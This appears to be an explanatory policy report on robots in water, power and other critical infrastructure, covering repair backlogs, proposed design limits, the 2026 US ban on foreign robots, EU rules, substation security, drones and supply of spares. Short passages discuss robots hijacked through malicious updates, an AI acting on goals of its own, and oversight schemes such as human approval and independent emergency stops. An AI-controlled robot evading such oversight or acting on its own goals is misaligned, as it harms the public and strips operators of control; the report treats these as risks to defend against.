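Nobody appears to publish a count of the robots that work in water, communications or data centres, but sales figures suggest that there are few. Suppliers in the International Federation of Robotics' sample sold about 130,000 professional robots outside transport and logistics in 2025, and that total includes robots for cleaning, farming, hospitals and every other use. The robots in Sharma and Pursiainen's survey mostly do inspections, so if they all failed tomorrow, operators would have less information but could carry out repairs almost as before.

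That would change if robots took over maintenance and the delivery of fuel and parts. Vermeer and colleagues expect that after an attack through robots, there would be too few trained people to make repairs, and that finding out what had gone wrong and restoring trust in the machines would take a massive effort. Even robots that still worked might have to stand idle while people waited for water.

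A backlog of repairs grows the way a backlog of containers does. Suppose a region's water network develops 100 faults a day. Robots can repair 100 a day, and the few remaining human crews 20. If a shared flaw stops the robots for ten days, the crews fall behind by 80 faults a day, so 800 are waiting when the robots return. Robots and crews together can then repair only 20 more faults a day than the network develops, so clearing the backlog takes another 40 days. If the company had kept enough people for 60 repairs a day, the backlog would have reached 400 and taken about a week to clear. In nearly all other months, those extra crews would seem a waste of money. If the robots also caused damage, faults would increase just as repair capacity fell.

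Repair robots would also create a new mutual dependence, since they need electricity and data from the services they repair. Korkali and colleagues' results suggest that this needn't be dangerous. A robot that can work for a day on its own battery, with maps and instructions stored on board, could help end a blackout. One that stops as soon as it loses its connection would be useless when the network needed repair, and if the service couldn't run without the robot, linking the two would do more harm than good.

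There is still a strong argument for using robots, because they can go where people can't. Sharma and Pursiainen point out that robots reduce people's exposure to danger in water pipes, sewers and other hazardous places. At Japan's wrecked Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, remotely controlled machines have inspected areas where the radiation would kill a person. Without robots, repairs in places like these would often be long delayed or not happen at all, so keeping human crews would not make up for losing the robots. Different makes of robot with separate software would be a better backup.

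Robots may be least dependable in the most serious emergencies. Sharma and Pursiainen argue that AI learns mainly from past data and can behave unpredictably in a crisis unlike any in that data. A failure that spreads across several sectors is likely to be such a crisis. They would let machines balance a grid automatically, because people can't react within milliseconds, but they want a person to approve each high-consequence step in restoring a service. Companies would therefore still need people who know how the service works without robots.

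## Limits on robots: design, security rules and import bans

Governments can limit what robots are able to do, who can give them orders and which ones companies may buy. Each kind of limit addresses some risks but not others. For example, an import ban can keep out a robot whose maker answers to a hostile government, but it does nothing about a domestically made robot with poor security.

### RAND's three layers

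Vermeer and colleagues arrange the protections in a pyramid. The base is safe design, meaning that a robot should cope with damage and software faults, and a person should monitor the crucial points of any hazardous job. The middle layer is security against tampering and hacking. The top is law, which includes makers' liability, safety standards and bans on the most dangerous uses, such as civilian robots that carry weapons.

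They also list example policies, which they say would need careful study before anyone adopted them. Five of their ideas matter most for infrastructure:

| Limit | Route to harm it mainly closes | Main cost | Who could evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No general AI in robot controllers | An AI with goals of its own, and hijackers who need robots to improvise | The flexibility that makes general robots worth buying | Makers with a loose definition of "narrow" AI |
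| Updates only by wire, at authorised chargers | Hijacking through an update | Slower security fixes | A hostile supplier, or whoever hacks one |
| Limits on speed, reach and force | Accidents | Slower work and lighter loads | An intruder with full control of the software |
| Safe shutdown | Accidents and robots out of control | Extra equipment and more interruptions | An intruder who has locked the operator out |
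| Only the functions a task needs | All of them, in part | More machines for the same work | Buyers who order capability they don't need |

Under the first limit, a robot would use narrow AI built for navigation and for its particular job. A general AI could help create it, but only if a person authorised and supervised the work. Vermeer and colleagues wrote the ban for artificial general intelligence, so regulators would have to decide whether it covers a robotics foundation model that can follow thousands of different instructions. Including such models would outlaw much of what humanoid makers are trying to build, while excluding them would let most of today's robots continue unchanged.

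Updating robots only while they stand at a charger would prevent a faulty update from arriving in the middle of a job. It wouldn't stop a supplier from writing a malicious update, because the authorised charger would deliver that too. Staggering the updates would help more with common-cause failure. If a maker updates 20 robots in a fleet of 2,000 and waits a day before updating the rest, an update that fails at once stops 1% of the fleet instead of all of it. However, an urgent security fix would reach the other 1,980 robots a day late, and a fault that takes a week to appear would still reach the whole fleet.

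One reason to limit robots' speed is to reduce the energy of collisions. A moving robot's kinetic energy is ½*mv*², where *m* is its mass and *v* its speed, so halving the speed cuts the energy to a quarter. A 60-kilogram robot carries 270 joules at 3 metres a second and about 68 at half that speed, but a 300-metre delivery then takes 200 seconds instead of 100. A weak motor is a better safeguard than a software setting because an intruder can't override it through software. With either safeguard, a robot can still block a gate.

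Vermeer and colleagues propose that a robot being shut down should first avoid people, then avoid critical infrastructure, then go somewhere safe and wait for repair. Baidu's taxis in Wuhan show why simply stopping isn't enough. But the proposal requires robots to have a receiver for shutdown orders, while the same list of proposals would ban most other wireless reception to keep hijackers out. Any receiver the law requires would also need protection, because the wrong person could use it to send a stop order. In 2023, unauthorised stop signals halted trains in Poland.

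The last limit applies the cybersecurity principle of least functionality. A robot that never handles objects should have no arms, and one that follows a fixed route doesn't need a computer powerful enough to run general AI. Anyone who wanted to add a capability would have to justify it. This is probably the strongest of the five limits, because a missing arm protects people equally well against a hijacker, a malicious owner, a hostile supplier, a misguided AI and an accident. But it conflicts with the commercial case for humanoids. Suppose a hospital has three jobs that each take four hours a day. One general robot could do them all in 12 hours, while three specialised robots would each stand idle for 20.

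### Few limits come free

Vermeer and colleagues admit that "few—if any" comprehensive restrictions on combinations of abilities would leave economic competitiveness unharmed. Most of the features that make a robot useful would also make it dangerous in the wrong hands. They therefore want rules to depend on the setting as well as the machine. A robot vacuum would need almost no regulation in a home and some on a military base, but it would be banned from the Oval Office, where saving a little labour isn't worth the risk of espionage.

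Limits on robots would be hard to enforce. Criminals can build robots that ignore the rules, and honest companies can design products that obey the wording of a ban while defeating its purpose. Inspectors would struggle to check millions of machines. A ban on robots with general AI would restrict law-abiding makers the most. That still has some value, because hijackers depend on robots that law-abiding makers have sold.

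One proposal is a permanent authority, comparable to the US aviation regulator. Its supporters want governments to start setting it up now, while designs and standards are still easy to change. The argument for starting now is sound for security rules, which would be useful whatever AI can eventually do. It is weaker for bans on abilities that hardly any robot has yet, because legislators would have to guess which combinations of abilities will be dangerous.

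### The US import ban of July 2026

On 28 July 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which authorises equipment that uses radio, added foreign-made "advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List of equipment and services judged to pose an unacceptable security risk. Other bodies make that judgement, in this case a group of agencies convened by the White House, which had sent the FCC its finding the day before (FCC, 2026). The agencies concluded that reliance on foreign robots could disrupt the economy and national security, and that the robots' network connections endangered critical infrastructure. Hostile actors could use the machines to watch Americans or "remotely commandeer the robots".

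The agencies supported this with the case of an outsider who gained access to as many as 7,000 foreign-made robots in American homes, according to National Law Review's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List*. This is apparently the DJI vacuum incident, although not all of those vacuums were in the United States.

According to the law firm Steptoe, the definition covers machines that move on the ground, operate at a distance from a person, weigh more than 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms) together with any docking station, and have a sensor, a network connection and software that controls them. It includes humanoids and robot dogs, as well as ordinary robot vacuums and lawnmowers. It excludes driverless cars, trains, underwater vehicles, medical robots and arms fixed to the floor. It also excludes drones, because foreign-made ones had been on the list since December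 2025.

A robot counts as foreign-made unless its maker builds it in the United States and American parts account for more than 65% of the total cost of its parts. That threshold rises to 75% in 2029. A robot that a US company assembles in Ohio from mostly Asian parts is therefore foreign-made.

### Why approved models stay on sale

Most electronic devices need the FCC's authorisation before anyone can import or sell them in the United States. The Covered List blocks new authorisations but doesn't cancel old ones. According to the FCC's fact sheet (2026), shops can keep importing and selling previously authorised models, and owners can keep using them. As a result, an old model with known flaws can stay on sale while the same maker's more secure replacement can't enter the market. The federal government can also keep buying foreign robots, because the restriction doesn't apply to its purchases.

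Under a rule that took effect in December 2025, makers of listed equipment may not change products that the FCC has already authorised, even by updating their software. Without an exception, the ban would have stopped makers from fixing security flaws in robots that Americans already owned. The FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026), issued the same day as the ban, lets those robots receive software updates until at least 1 January 2029.

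The exception is sensible, but it lets Chinese makers keep sending updates to every authorised robot they have sold in the United States, which is the route of attack that most worries RAND. The FCC had no easy choice, because blocking updates would reduce the risk from the supplier but leave the robots more exposed to other attackers.

Changes to hardware need separate permission. The law firm Wiley's *Covered List Roundup* reports that in October the FCC allowed some hardware changes to an already authorised robot for the first time, and that permanent rules are still pending. The permission appears to have gone to Intel, since TechRadar's *The FCC has started to ban gadgets with 'foreign surveillance chips' inside* reported a waiver for the company's foreign-made factory robots.

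### How a foreign robot can win approval

A maker can ask the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department, to rule that its robot poses no unacceptable risk. Applications must arrive by 1 January 2028. According to Steptoe, the applicant must name its owners and directors, disclose any foreign government influence, give the origin of the software and every component, identify single points of failure in its supply chain, and provide a dated plan for moving production to the United States. Officials also assess security risks in general, but Steptoe's list doesn't include the result of an independent attempt to break into the robot.

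The FCC (2026) announced the first approval for a robot on 9 September, covering four lawnmower models from the Swedish company Husqvarna. ANSCER Robotics, an Indian maker of warehouse robots, won approval nine days later. Steptoe's *FCC Conditional Approvals For Advanced Robots Show A Path Forward For Manufacturers* reports that neither approval has an end date, but each depends on the company keeping to its plan for US production and on further vetting of the products. The Californian company Matic Robots later won approval for a floor cleaner, according to ExecutiveGov's *FCC Removes 4 Drones From Covered List After DOW Approval* (2026). Dreid's *FCC Adds Exemptions To Drone, Router, Robotics Bans* (2026) described further exemptions in November.

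By late November, 71 companies had won approval across drones, internet routers, inverters and robots, and the average review time had fallen from 40 days to 24, according to Steptoe's *FCC Moves Full Speed Ahead On Covered List* (2026). It would be hard to examine a complex robot's software thoroughly in that time.

### China's objection and the cost to US firms

When the FCC listed foreign drones in December 2025, China's foreign ministry accused the United States of stretching the idea of national security and discriminating against Chinese companies. The robot listing is open to the same complaint. It applies to every country, but Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* says China is widely understood to be the target. Chinese makers would also find it hardest to give satisfactory answers to questions about foreign government influence.

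China has a point about the ban's mixed motives. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the ban, calls it mainly a security measure but welcomes the "protected commercial market" it creates for US makers. The approval process also rewards companies for building factories in the United States. The security concern can still be valid. Telecoms companies found it slow and expensive to remove Chinese equipment once their networks relied on it, and the ban came before robots had become as hard to replace.

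US companies that buy robots will bear some of the cost. The law firm Cleary (2026) advised logistics, warehousing, farming, retail and manufacturing businesses to check whether the rules affect their suppliers. The industry association CCIA estimates on its site Project DisCo that the FCC's restrictions based on place of manufacture could cost US industry and consumers about $4.4 billion over five years. CCIA represents technology companies and wants narrower rules that treat allies' products differently, so its estimate is probably high. The FCC says approved companies have promised $4.4 billion of investment and 4,700 jobs. The two dollar figures match by coincidence, and neither measures security.

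Tariffs or quotas could add further costs. On 28 October, President Trump ordered trade negotiations over imported robots and their parts and said both measures were possible, according to Steptoe's *Robotics Proclamation Adds Urgency To FCC Conditional Approval Planning* (2026).

### Does country of origin address the flaws?

The agencies' best argument, quoted by ClearanceJobs, is that US buyers have "limited visibility into the development practices and software provenance" of foreign robots, so flaws are more likely to go unrepaired. Country of origin also matters a great deal if the danger is a hostile government using a maker's own updates.

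Where a robot is made matters much less for hijacking. Researchers have found serious flaws in robots from the Chinese companies Unitree, DJI and Ecovacs, but also in the Vision 60 robot dog from Ghost Robotics of Philadelphia and in factory arms from Denmark's Universal Robots. The flaw that may have exposed the most machines was in a cloud service run by SharkNinja, a US company. SharkNinja makes most of its products in Asia, so the ban may well cover its new vacuums, but making them in the US wouldn't have fixed the flaw, which was on the company's servers.

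These cases show that an American label is no evidence that a robot is secure, though they can't show whether Chinese robots have more flaws on average. A buyer for a power station would learn more from an independent test and the maker's record of fixing flaws than from where the robot was made.

Since 13 October, the FCC has also refused new authorisation to devices that contain certain processing components from companies on the list, such as Huawei, wherever the finished product comes from. The rule therefore covers a risky part in an American robot, but the FCC still judges the part by its maker rather than by how well it works.

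### Bills in Congress

Congress has been trying to close the ban's gap for federal buyers. The House of Representatives narrowly passed its annual defence bill on 22 July 2026 (Defense Daily, *House Narrowly Votes To Pass $1.15 Trillion FY ‘27 NDAA*). Chen (2026), in *US eyes ban on Chinese humanoid robots as US-China tech rivalry intensifies*, reported that the bill would bar the armed forces from using Chinese robots. The Senate had failed to open debate on its own version eight days earlier, when a procedural vote of 50 to 46 fell short (MeriTalk, *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*).

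In mid-October, Cooper and Burke (2026) were still comparing the House's bill with a Senate committee's draft in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. The robot clause will become law only if it survives negotiations between the chambers and the president signs the final bill.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *GUARD Act of 2026* (2026) would give a national security agency a year to decide whether certain humanoids and robot dogs belong on the Covered List. The July listing already includes both kinds, so the bill would now mainly help by putting the restriction in statute, where a later administration couldn't remove it so easily. The American Security Robotics Act would stop federal agencies from buying or operating ground robots from China and other adversaries, a wider rule than the defence bill's. Both were proposals this summer,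 and each will lapse if the current Congress doesn't pass it before its term ends on 3 January 2027.

### The European approach

European Union law pays more attention to how a company builds and maintains a robot than to where:

| Law | What it requires | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | Secure design, repairs for flaws, and reports of flaws that attackers are using | Reports since 11 September 2026, the rest from 11 December 2027 |
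| Machinery Regulation | Controls that withstand foreseeable malicious interference, and remote supervision of autonomous mobile machines where relevant | From 20 January 2027 |
| AI Act, on safety components of infrastructure | Risk management, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity | From 2 December 2027 |

The Cyber Resilience Act fits the known flaws best. It covers a maker's cloud service if the robot needs that service to work, and the DJI and Shark flaws were in such services. Makers will have to repair flaws for at least five years in most cases, and they already have to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that someone is exploiting one. The Act also treats old models differently from the US ban. Robots that reached the market before December 2027 are exempt from most of its duties, but each new unit sold after that must comply, even if the design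 is years old. The Act excludes cars covered by the EU's vehicle-approval rules, which have their own security requirements.

The Machinery Regulation turns some of RAND's ideas into law. For autonomous mobile machines, the supervision link may only let a person start or stop the machine or move it to a safe position. This applies the principle of least functionality to a radio link, since anyone who misused it could take only those actions. An outside body must also check safety components that rely on machine learning and can change their own behaviour. However, the regulation mainly covers injury and damage, so a robot could comply with it and still halt a port for two days by stopping safely.

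The AI Act's rules for infrastructure cover only AI that serves as a safety component in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. They would probably cover an AI that guards against dangerous pressure in a water main, but probably not a robot that photographs the same pipe. Ports and fuel depots are not on the list. The duties were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment that summer delayed them until December 2027. For AI inside products that other EU safety laws already cover, the new date is 2 August 2028.

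Europe's approach has the opposite weakness to the American one, because a supplier could meet every security requirement, pass its checks and still send a hostile update in a crisis. In January 2026, the European Commission proposed powers to restrict high-risk suppliers in critical sectors, which would bring the two systems closer together. Most of the European requirements haven't taken effect, so it isn't yet known how well they work.

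### Which gaps have closed since 2025

In *Embodied AI*, Perlo and colleagues compared US, EU and British policies and concluded that rules written for industrial robots and driverless cars were insufficient for robots with more general abilities. They recommended compulsory testing and certification, clearer liability, and plans for the economic and social disruption such robots could cause.

Only Europe has made progress on certification, and that progress is partial. The outside checks under the Machinery Regulation apply to particular safety functions, so no one has to certify what a general robot might do if given a harmful order. The US approval process applies only to foreign robots and examines ownership and supply chains. Britain's 2024 law on automated vehicles doesn't cover humanoids or robot dogs.

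The EU's new product liability directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, holds makers responsible for defects that their updates introduce, and lets courts presume a defect when technical complexity makes one too hard to prove. It compensates individuals for harm such as injury but doesn't cover companies, so a port that lost a week's business would have to rely on its contract with the robot maker or on national law. The Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025, and in the United States liability remains mostly a matter of state law.

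These measures do little to address Perlo and colleagues' concern about economic disruption or the danger of common-cause failure. None of them limits how many robots may depend on one cloud service, or how much of an essential service may depend on one fleet. Even if a maker complied with American and European law, one bad update from it could still stop every robot in a city. The measures also include no equivalent of Vivek and colleagues' suggestion to divide connected cars among 20 separate networks.

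## Protecting sites and restoring service

Rules on how companies make or sell robots will not stop every hijacked or faulty one, so the places that robots could damage need protection too. Preventive measures such as fences, guards, cameras and police work make an attack less likely to succeed. These places also need resilience, meaning spare parts, alternative routes and people who can repair the damage or work around it, so that a successful attack has less effect.

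If a site faces *λ* attacks a year, each with a probability *p* of succeeding, and each success causes a loss of *C*, the average annual loss is *λpC*. Halving *p* therefore helps as much as halving *C*. But *p* depends heavily on the attacker. A fence that stops most people won't stop a drone or a cleaning robot that already works inside. *C* depends mostly on the service. If a waterworks can switch to a second pump in another building, the loss is about the same whether a saboteur, a hijacked robot, a bad update or a flood wrecked the first one.

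Prevention matters most where damage would hurt people immediately, as at a chemical works or a large dam, because resilience can't help those the attack kills. Resilience also weakens when many sites need the same spare parts and repair crews. Even so, the US government has shifted its cybersecurity strategy from prevention towards resilience, and the acting head of its cybersecurity agency, CISA, considers major disruptions inevitable (Geller, 2026, *Major critical infrastructure disruptions are inevitable, acting CISA chief says*).

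### What the CIP-014 standard requires

In North America, a binding standard called CIP-014 covers the physical security of the most important substations. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes it, and the US energy regulator, FERC, approves it. NERC's *CIP-014-4* (2025), a draft of the newest version, sets out the main steps:

1. The owner lists its transmission substations that meet the standard's criteria.
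2. It simulates the loss of each one to see whether the wider grid would become unstable, break apart or suffer a cascade.
3. An independent expert checks the results.
4. For each substation whose loss would have such an effect, and for the control centre that runs it, the owner assesses the threats, including past attacks on similar sites and warnings from the police.
5. The owner writes and carries out a security plan, which outside specialists review.

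The plan can include resilience measures as well as barriers. The standard leaves out most substations because losing them would cause only a local blackout. A blackout the size of Moore County's is below the standard's threshold, regardless of how much it harms residents. The standard also exempts the protected areas of nuclear plants, which have their own security regulators.

That gap was debated publicly after the attacks of late 2022. FERC asked NERC whether the standard should cover more substations, whether owners were assessing them properly, and whether every site on the main grid needed a minimum level of protection. Robb (2023), NERC's chief executive, told FERC that the evidence didn't suggest that any substation outside the criteria could bring down the wider grid. He also opposed a uniform minimum for the time being, because cameras alone can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars,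 risks vary between regions, and some utilities can replace a damaged substation's equipment quickly. But he agreed that owners' assessments were inconsistent and that some lacked proper technical studies.

FERC approved the revised standard on 10 September 2026, according to Ampyx Cyber's *CIP-014-4 Approved* (2026). Owners must document their method, simulate how the grid would behave in the moments after a loss, and include any substation close to the one they are assessing. They must comply by 1 October 2028, almost six years after the attacks. IESO, Ontario's grid operator, confirms in its *Summary of Proposed Reliability Standard CIP-014-4* (2026) that the rules on security plans stay much the same and that the standard covers no additional substations.

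NERC's case against a uniform minimum level of protection is fairly strong, because most of the money would go to places that nobody will attack. The case is less reassuring about the many local blackouts that robots might cause on the same night, because the standard assesses one location at a time and isn't designed to measure that danger. Still, fencing every small substation would be an expensive response, and spare equipment and repair crews would probably achieve more.

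Police can also prevent attacks without any change to a site. Robb reported that in February 2023 law enforcement stopped a plot to cut power to most of Baltimore. A hijacker who used robots instead of accomplices would be harder to catch this way.

### Who may detect or stop a drone

The owner of a US substation generally may not bring down a drone flying over it, because US law treats drones as aircraft and the aviation regulator, the FAA, allows very few exceptions. According to Utility Dive, utilities can therefore deal with a drone only once it is safely on the ground, which a NERC spokesperson said "is often too late". Owners can generally use cameras and radar to detect drones, but equipment that reads a drone's radio signals may break wiretapping laws.

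Until recently, only a few federal departments had clear authority to stop drones. A defence law signed in December 2025 extended that authority to state and local police, who must first complete federal training. This should help most where police are already present, such as at a stadium or a large port. The law doesn't give utilities the same authority, and the Edison Electric Institute, which represents investor-owned utilities, is asking for some.

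There are good reasons to be careful about letting companies bring down drones. Shots at a drone may hit something else, and a falling drone can hurt people below. Police in Denmark couldn't confirm a drone in any of 7,000 reports, so a company that acted on a sighting might endanger a helicopter it mistook for a drone.

Each European country decides who may stop a drone, and it is usually the police or the armed forces, not the site's owner. After the sightings of autumn 2025, several governments moved to widen those powers. Lithuania's parliament made it easier for soldiers to shoot down drones that enter the country's airspace illegally. Germany's cabinet approved bills to strengthen the federal police's powers and let the armed forces fire on dangerous drones when police need help. The law at the time let soldiers helping the police do little more than force a drone away or fire warning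 shots. Britain's government announced similar powers for soldiers, but only around military bases, so those powers wouldn't cover a civilian power station.

### Keep-out zones

A keep-out zone is an area that a robot is programmed not to enter. The robot compares its position with a digital map and stops or turns back when it reaches the boundary. Warehouse robots and robot lawnmowers have used keep-out zones for years.

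The United States is still writing its rules for drones over infrastructure. Congress told the FAA in 2016 to let owners of certain sites request drone flight restrictions, but Swisher still described the rule as a proposal in August 2026. European Union countries can already declare zones where drones may not fly or must meet extra conditions, and many newer drones must warn their pilots about these zones.

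California applies the same idea to driverless cars. Since July 2026, emergency officials have been able to send a company the outline of an area, and the company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid it. Such an order might have kept some Waymo cars away from the fires in San Francisco, although it couldn't have moved a car that was already waiting for remote help.

Keep-out zones stop only machines that are programmed to obey them. Until January 2025, software from DJI, the largest drone maker, blocked its drones from taking off in many restricted parts of the United States. DJI then replaced the block with a warning and left the decision to the pilot. This one company's decision changed a protection that had covered a large share of the country's drones.

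Zones still help guards notice an attacker, because they reduce the number of harmless machines near a site. Suppose 100 drones pass a power station in a month and one of them is hostile. If a zone keeps away 95 of the 99 harmless ones, guards have only five drones to investigate, including the hostile one.

### Supervising robots that work on site

Fences and zones don't protect against robots with insider access. Sharma and Pursiainen propose four ways to divide decisions between such robots and people. The table applies them to an imaginary robot that inspects a substation.

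| Oversight mode | The person's role | At the substation |
|---|---|---|
| Fully automated | None in routine operation | The robot stops when somebody steps in front of it |
| Human on the loop | Watches, and can interrupt or take over | The robot patrols and photographs equipment |
| Human in the loop | Must approve an action before it happens | The robot finds an overheating part, and an operator decides whether to disconnect it |
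| Human in command | Sets goals, limits and priorities | In a regional blackout, managers decide which sites robots inspect and what they may not touch |

One robot can therefore work in all four modes on the same day. The second and third modes differ most clearly when the person does nothing. A robot with a human on the loop carries on, so an inattentive supervisor may let a mistake through, while a robot with a human in the loop waits, so inattention causes a delay. Sharma and Pursiainen recommend these two modes for robots in the energy sector, and human command for large outages.

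Human approval works only if people have time to think about what they approve. Suppose 40 robots share one operator, each robot asks for approval once every two hours, and each decision takes two minutes. The operator then spends 40 minutes of every hour on 20 requests. If a storm causes widespread damage and each robot asks six times an hour, 240 requests arrive every hour, and they take eight hours to review. A queue forms, as it did in San Francisco, or the operator starts approving requests without reading them. Sharma and Pursiainen warn that a constant stream of alerts can overwhelm operators and want systems to show only what matters most. A utility could also decide in advance which requests can wait until the next day.

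Other safeguards limit the damage if supervision fails. A utility can keep its robots on a separate network from the computers that operate its switches, so that someone who hijacks a robot doesn't also control the grid. It can also limit permissions, so that the inspection robot can read temperatures but not operate equipment, and enter one yard but not the control room. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, list isolated networks and permissions based on a person's role as common security measures at utilities.

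An independent emergency stop cuts power to a robot's motors through a separate circuit that does not rely on the AI or the robot's main computer. Sharma and Pursiainen cite international guidance that recommends this kind of non-AI safety function for equipment that an AI controls. The stop has to suit the machine, because a wheeled robot can halt safely, while a humanoid may fall over and a drone will drop.

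Factories have used emergency stops for decades, and utilities have long experience with separate networks. Sharma and Pursiainen's scheme is conceptual, and they report no trials of it. No published study seems to have tested all these measures together on a robot fleet with general AI at a working infrastructure site. The individual measures are well understood, so the main uncertainty is whether people would still supervise the robots properly after months without a problem.

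### Spare equipment and outside crews

Restoring power quickly after serious damage depends largely on having the right parts nearby. The National Academies note that US utilities have built larger reserves of high-voltage transformers, and that companies which have traditionally lent one another crews after disasters now share critical equipment too.

Companies that share spares can keep fewer of them and still be less likely to run short. Suppose ten companies each own ten large transformers, each transformer has a 1% chance of failing in any year, and a replacement takes two years to arrive. If each company keeps one spare, ten in all, the chance that at least one company runs short during those two years is about 15%. If they share five spares instead, the chance is under 2%.

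The saving from sharing spares depends on transformers failing independently. If an attack destroyed one transformer at each of eight companies, ten separate spares would cover them all, but the shared pool of five would be three short. Pooled spares must also fit wherever they are needed, so Robb recommended more standard designs.

Transport is another obstacle, though engineers have shown they can overcome it. In 2012 a US government project moved three specially designed spare transformers from St. Louis to a substation near Houston, and crews had them running in less than a week, whereas a normal order can take years. The demonstration was planned, with a prepared route and a waiting crew, so replacing transformers in a real emergency would probably take longer.

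A utility can temporarily replace a smaller substation with a mobile one, which has a transformer, switches and protection equipment mounted on trailers. This can often restore supply within a day or two while crews repair the permanent site. Mobile substations can't replace the largest transformers because those are too heavy for a trailer on ordinary roads.

### The GridEx VIII exercise

Every two years NERC runs GridEx, an exercise in which utilities and governments practise responding to a fictional attack on the grid. The latest, GridEx VIII, took place in November 2025. SecurityWeek (2025) reported that the number of participants rose by nearly 50% from 2023, when more than 250 organisations took part. Most participants test their own plans, while senior executives and officials discuss a scenario round a table.

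In one exercise scenario, several drones attacked a nuclear power station's switchyard, where its electricity enters the grid, and a separate transformer station. According to Unmanned Airspace's *NERC*, this caused extensive load shedding, meaning that operators deliberately disconnected customers to keep the rest of the grid running. Nobody flew drones at a real site, so the exercise is evidence about how organisations would respond, not about how much damage drones could do.

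The main lesson about drones was that participants needed clearer legal guidance. Guidance varied between agencies, and participants weren't sure which detection equipment they could lawfully use. NERC asked the US and Canadian governments to combine and clarify the guidance, and to explain what help they would provide during an attack. It also wanted clear rules on restricting flights over infrastructure. According to ThreatBeat, another recommendation was for the organisations that co-ordinate the grid to communicate better during a large emergency.

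NERC published these lessons on 2 March 2026, and the next exercise is due in 2027 (American Public Power Association, 2026). That exercise would be a good opportunity to add robots already inside the fence. When drones arrive from outside, staff need to know who may stop them. If an inspection robot were hijacked, staff would also have to decide whether to trust the rest of the fleet.

Full-scale exercises can show whether a repair would work, which discussion can't. Idaho National Laboratory's *Does practice make perfect?* describes exercises in which cybersecurity teams and power operators have to work together to detect an attack and restore the system. These exercises reveal gaps between a plan and what people manage to do under pressure. In 2018 the US defence research agency DARPA went further and had crews restart an isolated grid on Plum Island, New York, while mock attackers interfered.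 Such exercises are slow and expensive, so few utilities can take part.

### What has shortened real outages

Manual operation is among the best-supported ways to restore service. After the 2015 cyberattack in Ukraine, operators could no longer rely on their computers, so they sent crews to the substations to turn the power back on by hand. They restored supply within about six hours, although the damaged control systems took far longer to repair. This worked because crews were available and the power equipment was intact.

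Storms provide more evidence about restoring service than attacks do because they happen more often. Hurricane Wilma cut off 3.2 million Florida Power & Light customers in 2005, and the company took 18 days to reconnect everyone. Hurricane Irma cut off 4.4 million in 2017, and full restoration took ten days. Between the two storms, the company spent nearly $3 billion on stronger poles, lines and other improvements. It also had a very large workforce after Irma, including crews from other companies. Because the storms differed, it's unclear how much each measure contributed, but luck is unlikely to explain why the company restored service faster with more customers to reconnect.

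Learning from past failures also seems to help. T&D World's *FERC, NERC Review Finds Bulk-Power System Improvements During Winter 2026* (2026) reports that the US grid came through severe cold early that year without significant disruptions. The review credits lessons from earlier storms and new cold-weather standards, but also emergency government orders that made more power available. Robb said the system had still come "close to the edge". Utilities can more easily postpone preparing for sabotage, because it has no yearly deadline as winter does.

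### Who pays

Utilities have reported spending $10 million to $15 million on substation security, according to Robb. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the losses it prevents. Suppose a utility has 50 substations that each supply 50,000 customers, and that without the spending, each substation has a 1% chance of a four-day blackout in the next 20 years. If each customer uses 30 kilowatt-hours a day, one blackout cuts supply by 6 million kilowatt-hours. At 15 cents each, the utility loses $900,000 in sales. Its customers lose $30 million if each missing kilowatt-hour costs them $5 in spoiled food, closed shops and cold homes.

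| Choice | Cost | Average saving for customers | Average sales the utility keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra security that prevents all the blackouts | $500 million ($10 million a site) | $15 million | $450,000 |
| One mobile substation that cuts each blackout to one day | $5 million | About $11 million | About $340,000 |

The savings are small because the utility should expect only half a blackout in 20 years across all 50 sites. Heavy security at every site would waste money even for society as a whole. The mobile substation would be worth buying for society, but the utility would pay $5 million to keep only $340,000 of sales. The figures are invented and leave out repair bills, but the gap between the two savings is real because most of the cost of a blackout falls on people who have no say in what the utility buys.

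The calculation changes for the few substations that CIP-014 protects. If losing one could start a cascade that cost $10 billion, a 1% chance of that would justify spending up to $100 million to prevent it. The mobile substation is worth less if ten sites fail on the same night, because it can help only one at a time.

Regulators can close part of the gap. Robb pointed out that US utilities can invest in protection beyond the standard after consulting the regulators who decide which costs they may recover, usually through customers' bills. Utilities also earn a return on much of the equipment they buy, so some may propose more than customers need, and regulators have to guard against that. Most ports and warehouses have no such arrangement. Their owners pay for protection themselves and weigh the cost against the business they could lose, without counting the losses of the lorry drivers and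 factories that depend on them.

Governments could pay directly for the spares needed only in the rarest cases. Congress asked the US Energy Department to plan a national reserve of large transformers, but in 2017 the department favoured encouraging the industry to expand its own shared stocks. That approach is cheaper and works well for breakdowns and most storms. It is harder to rely on the industry to prepare for an attack on many companies at once, because each company would have to pay for spares that it would probably never use and that its neighbours might need first.
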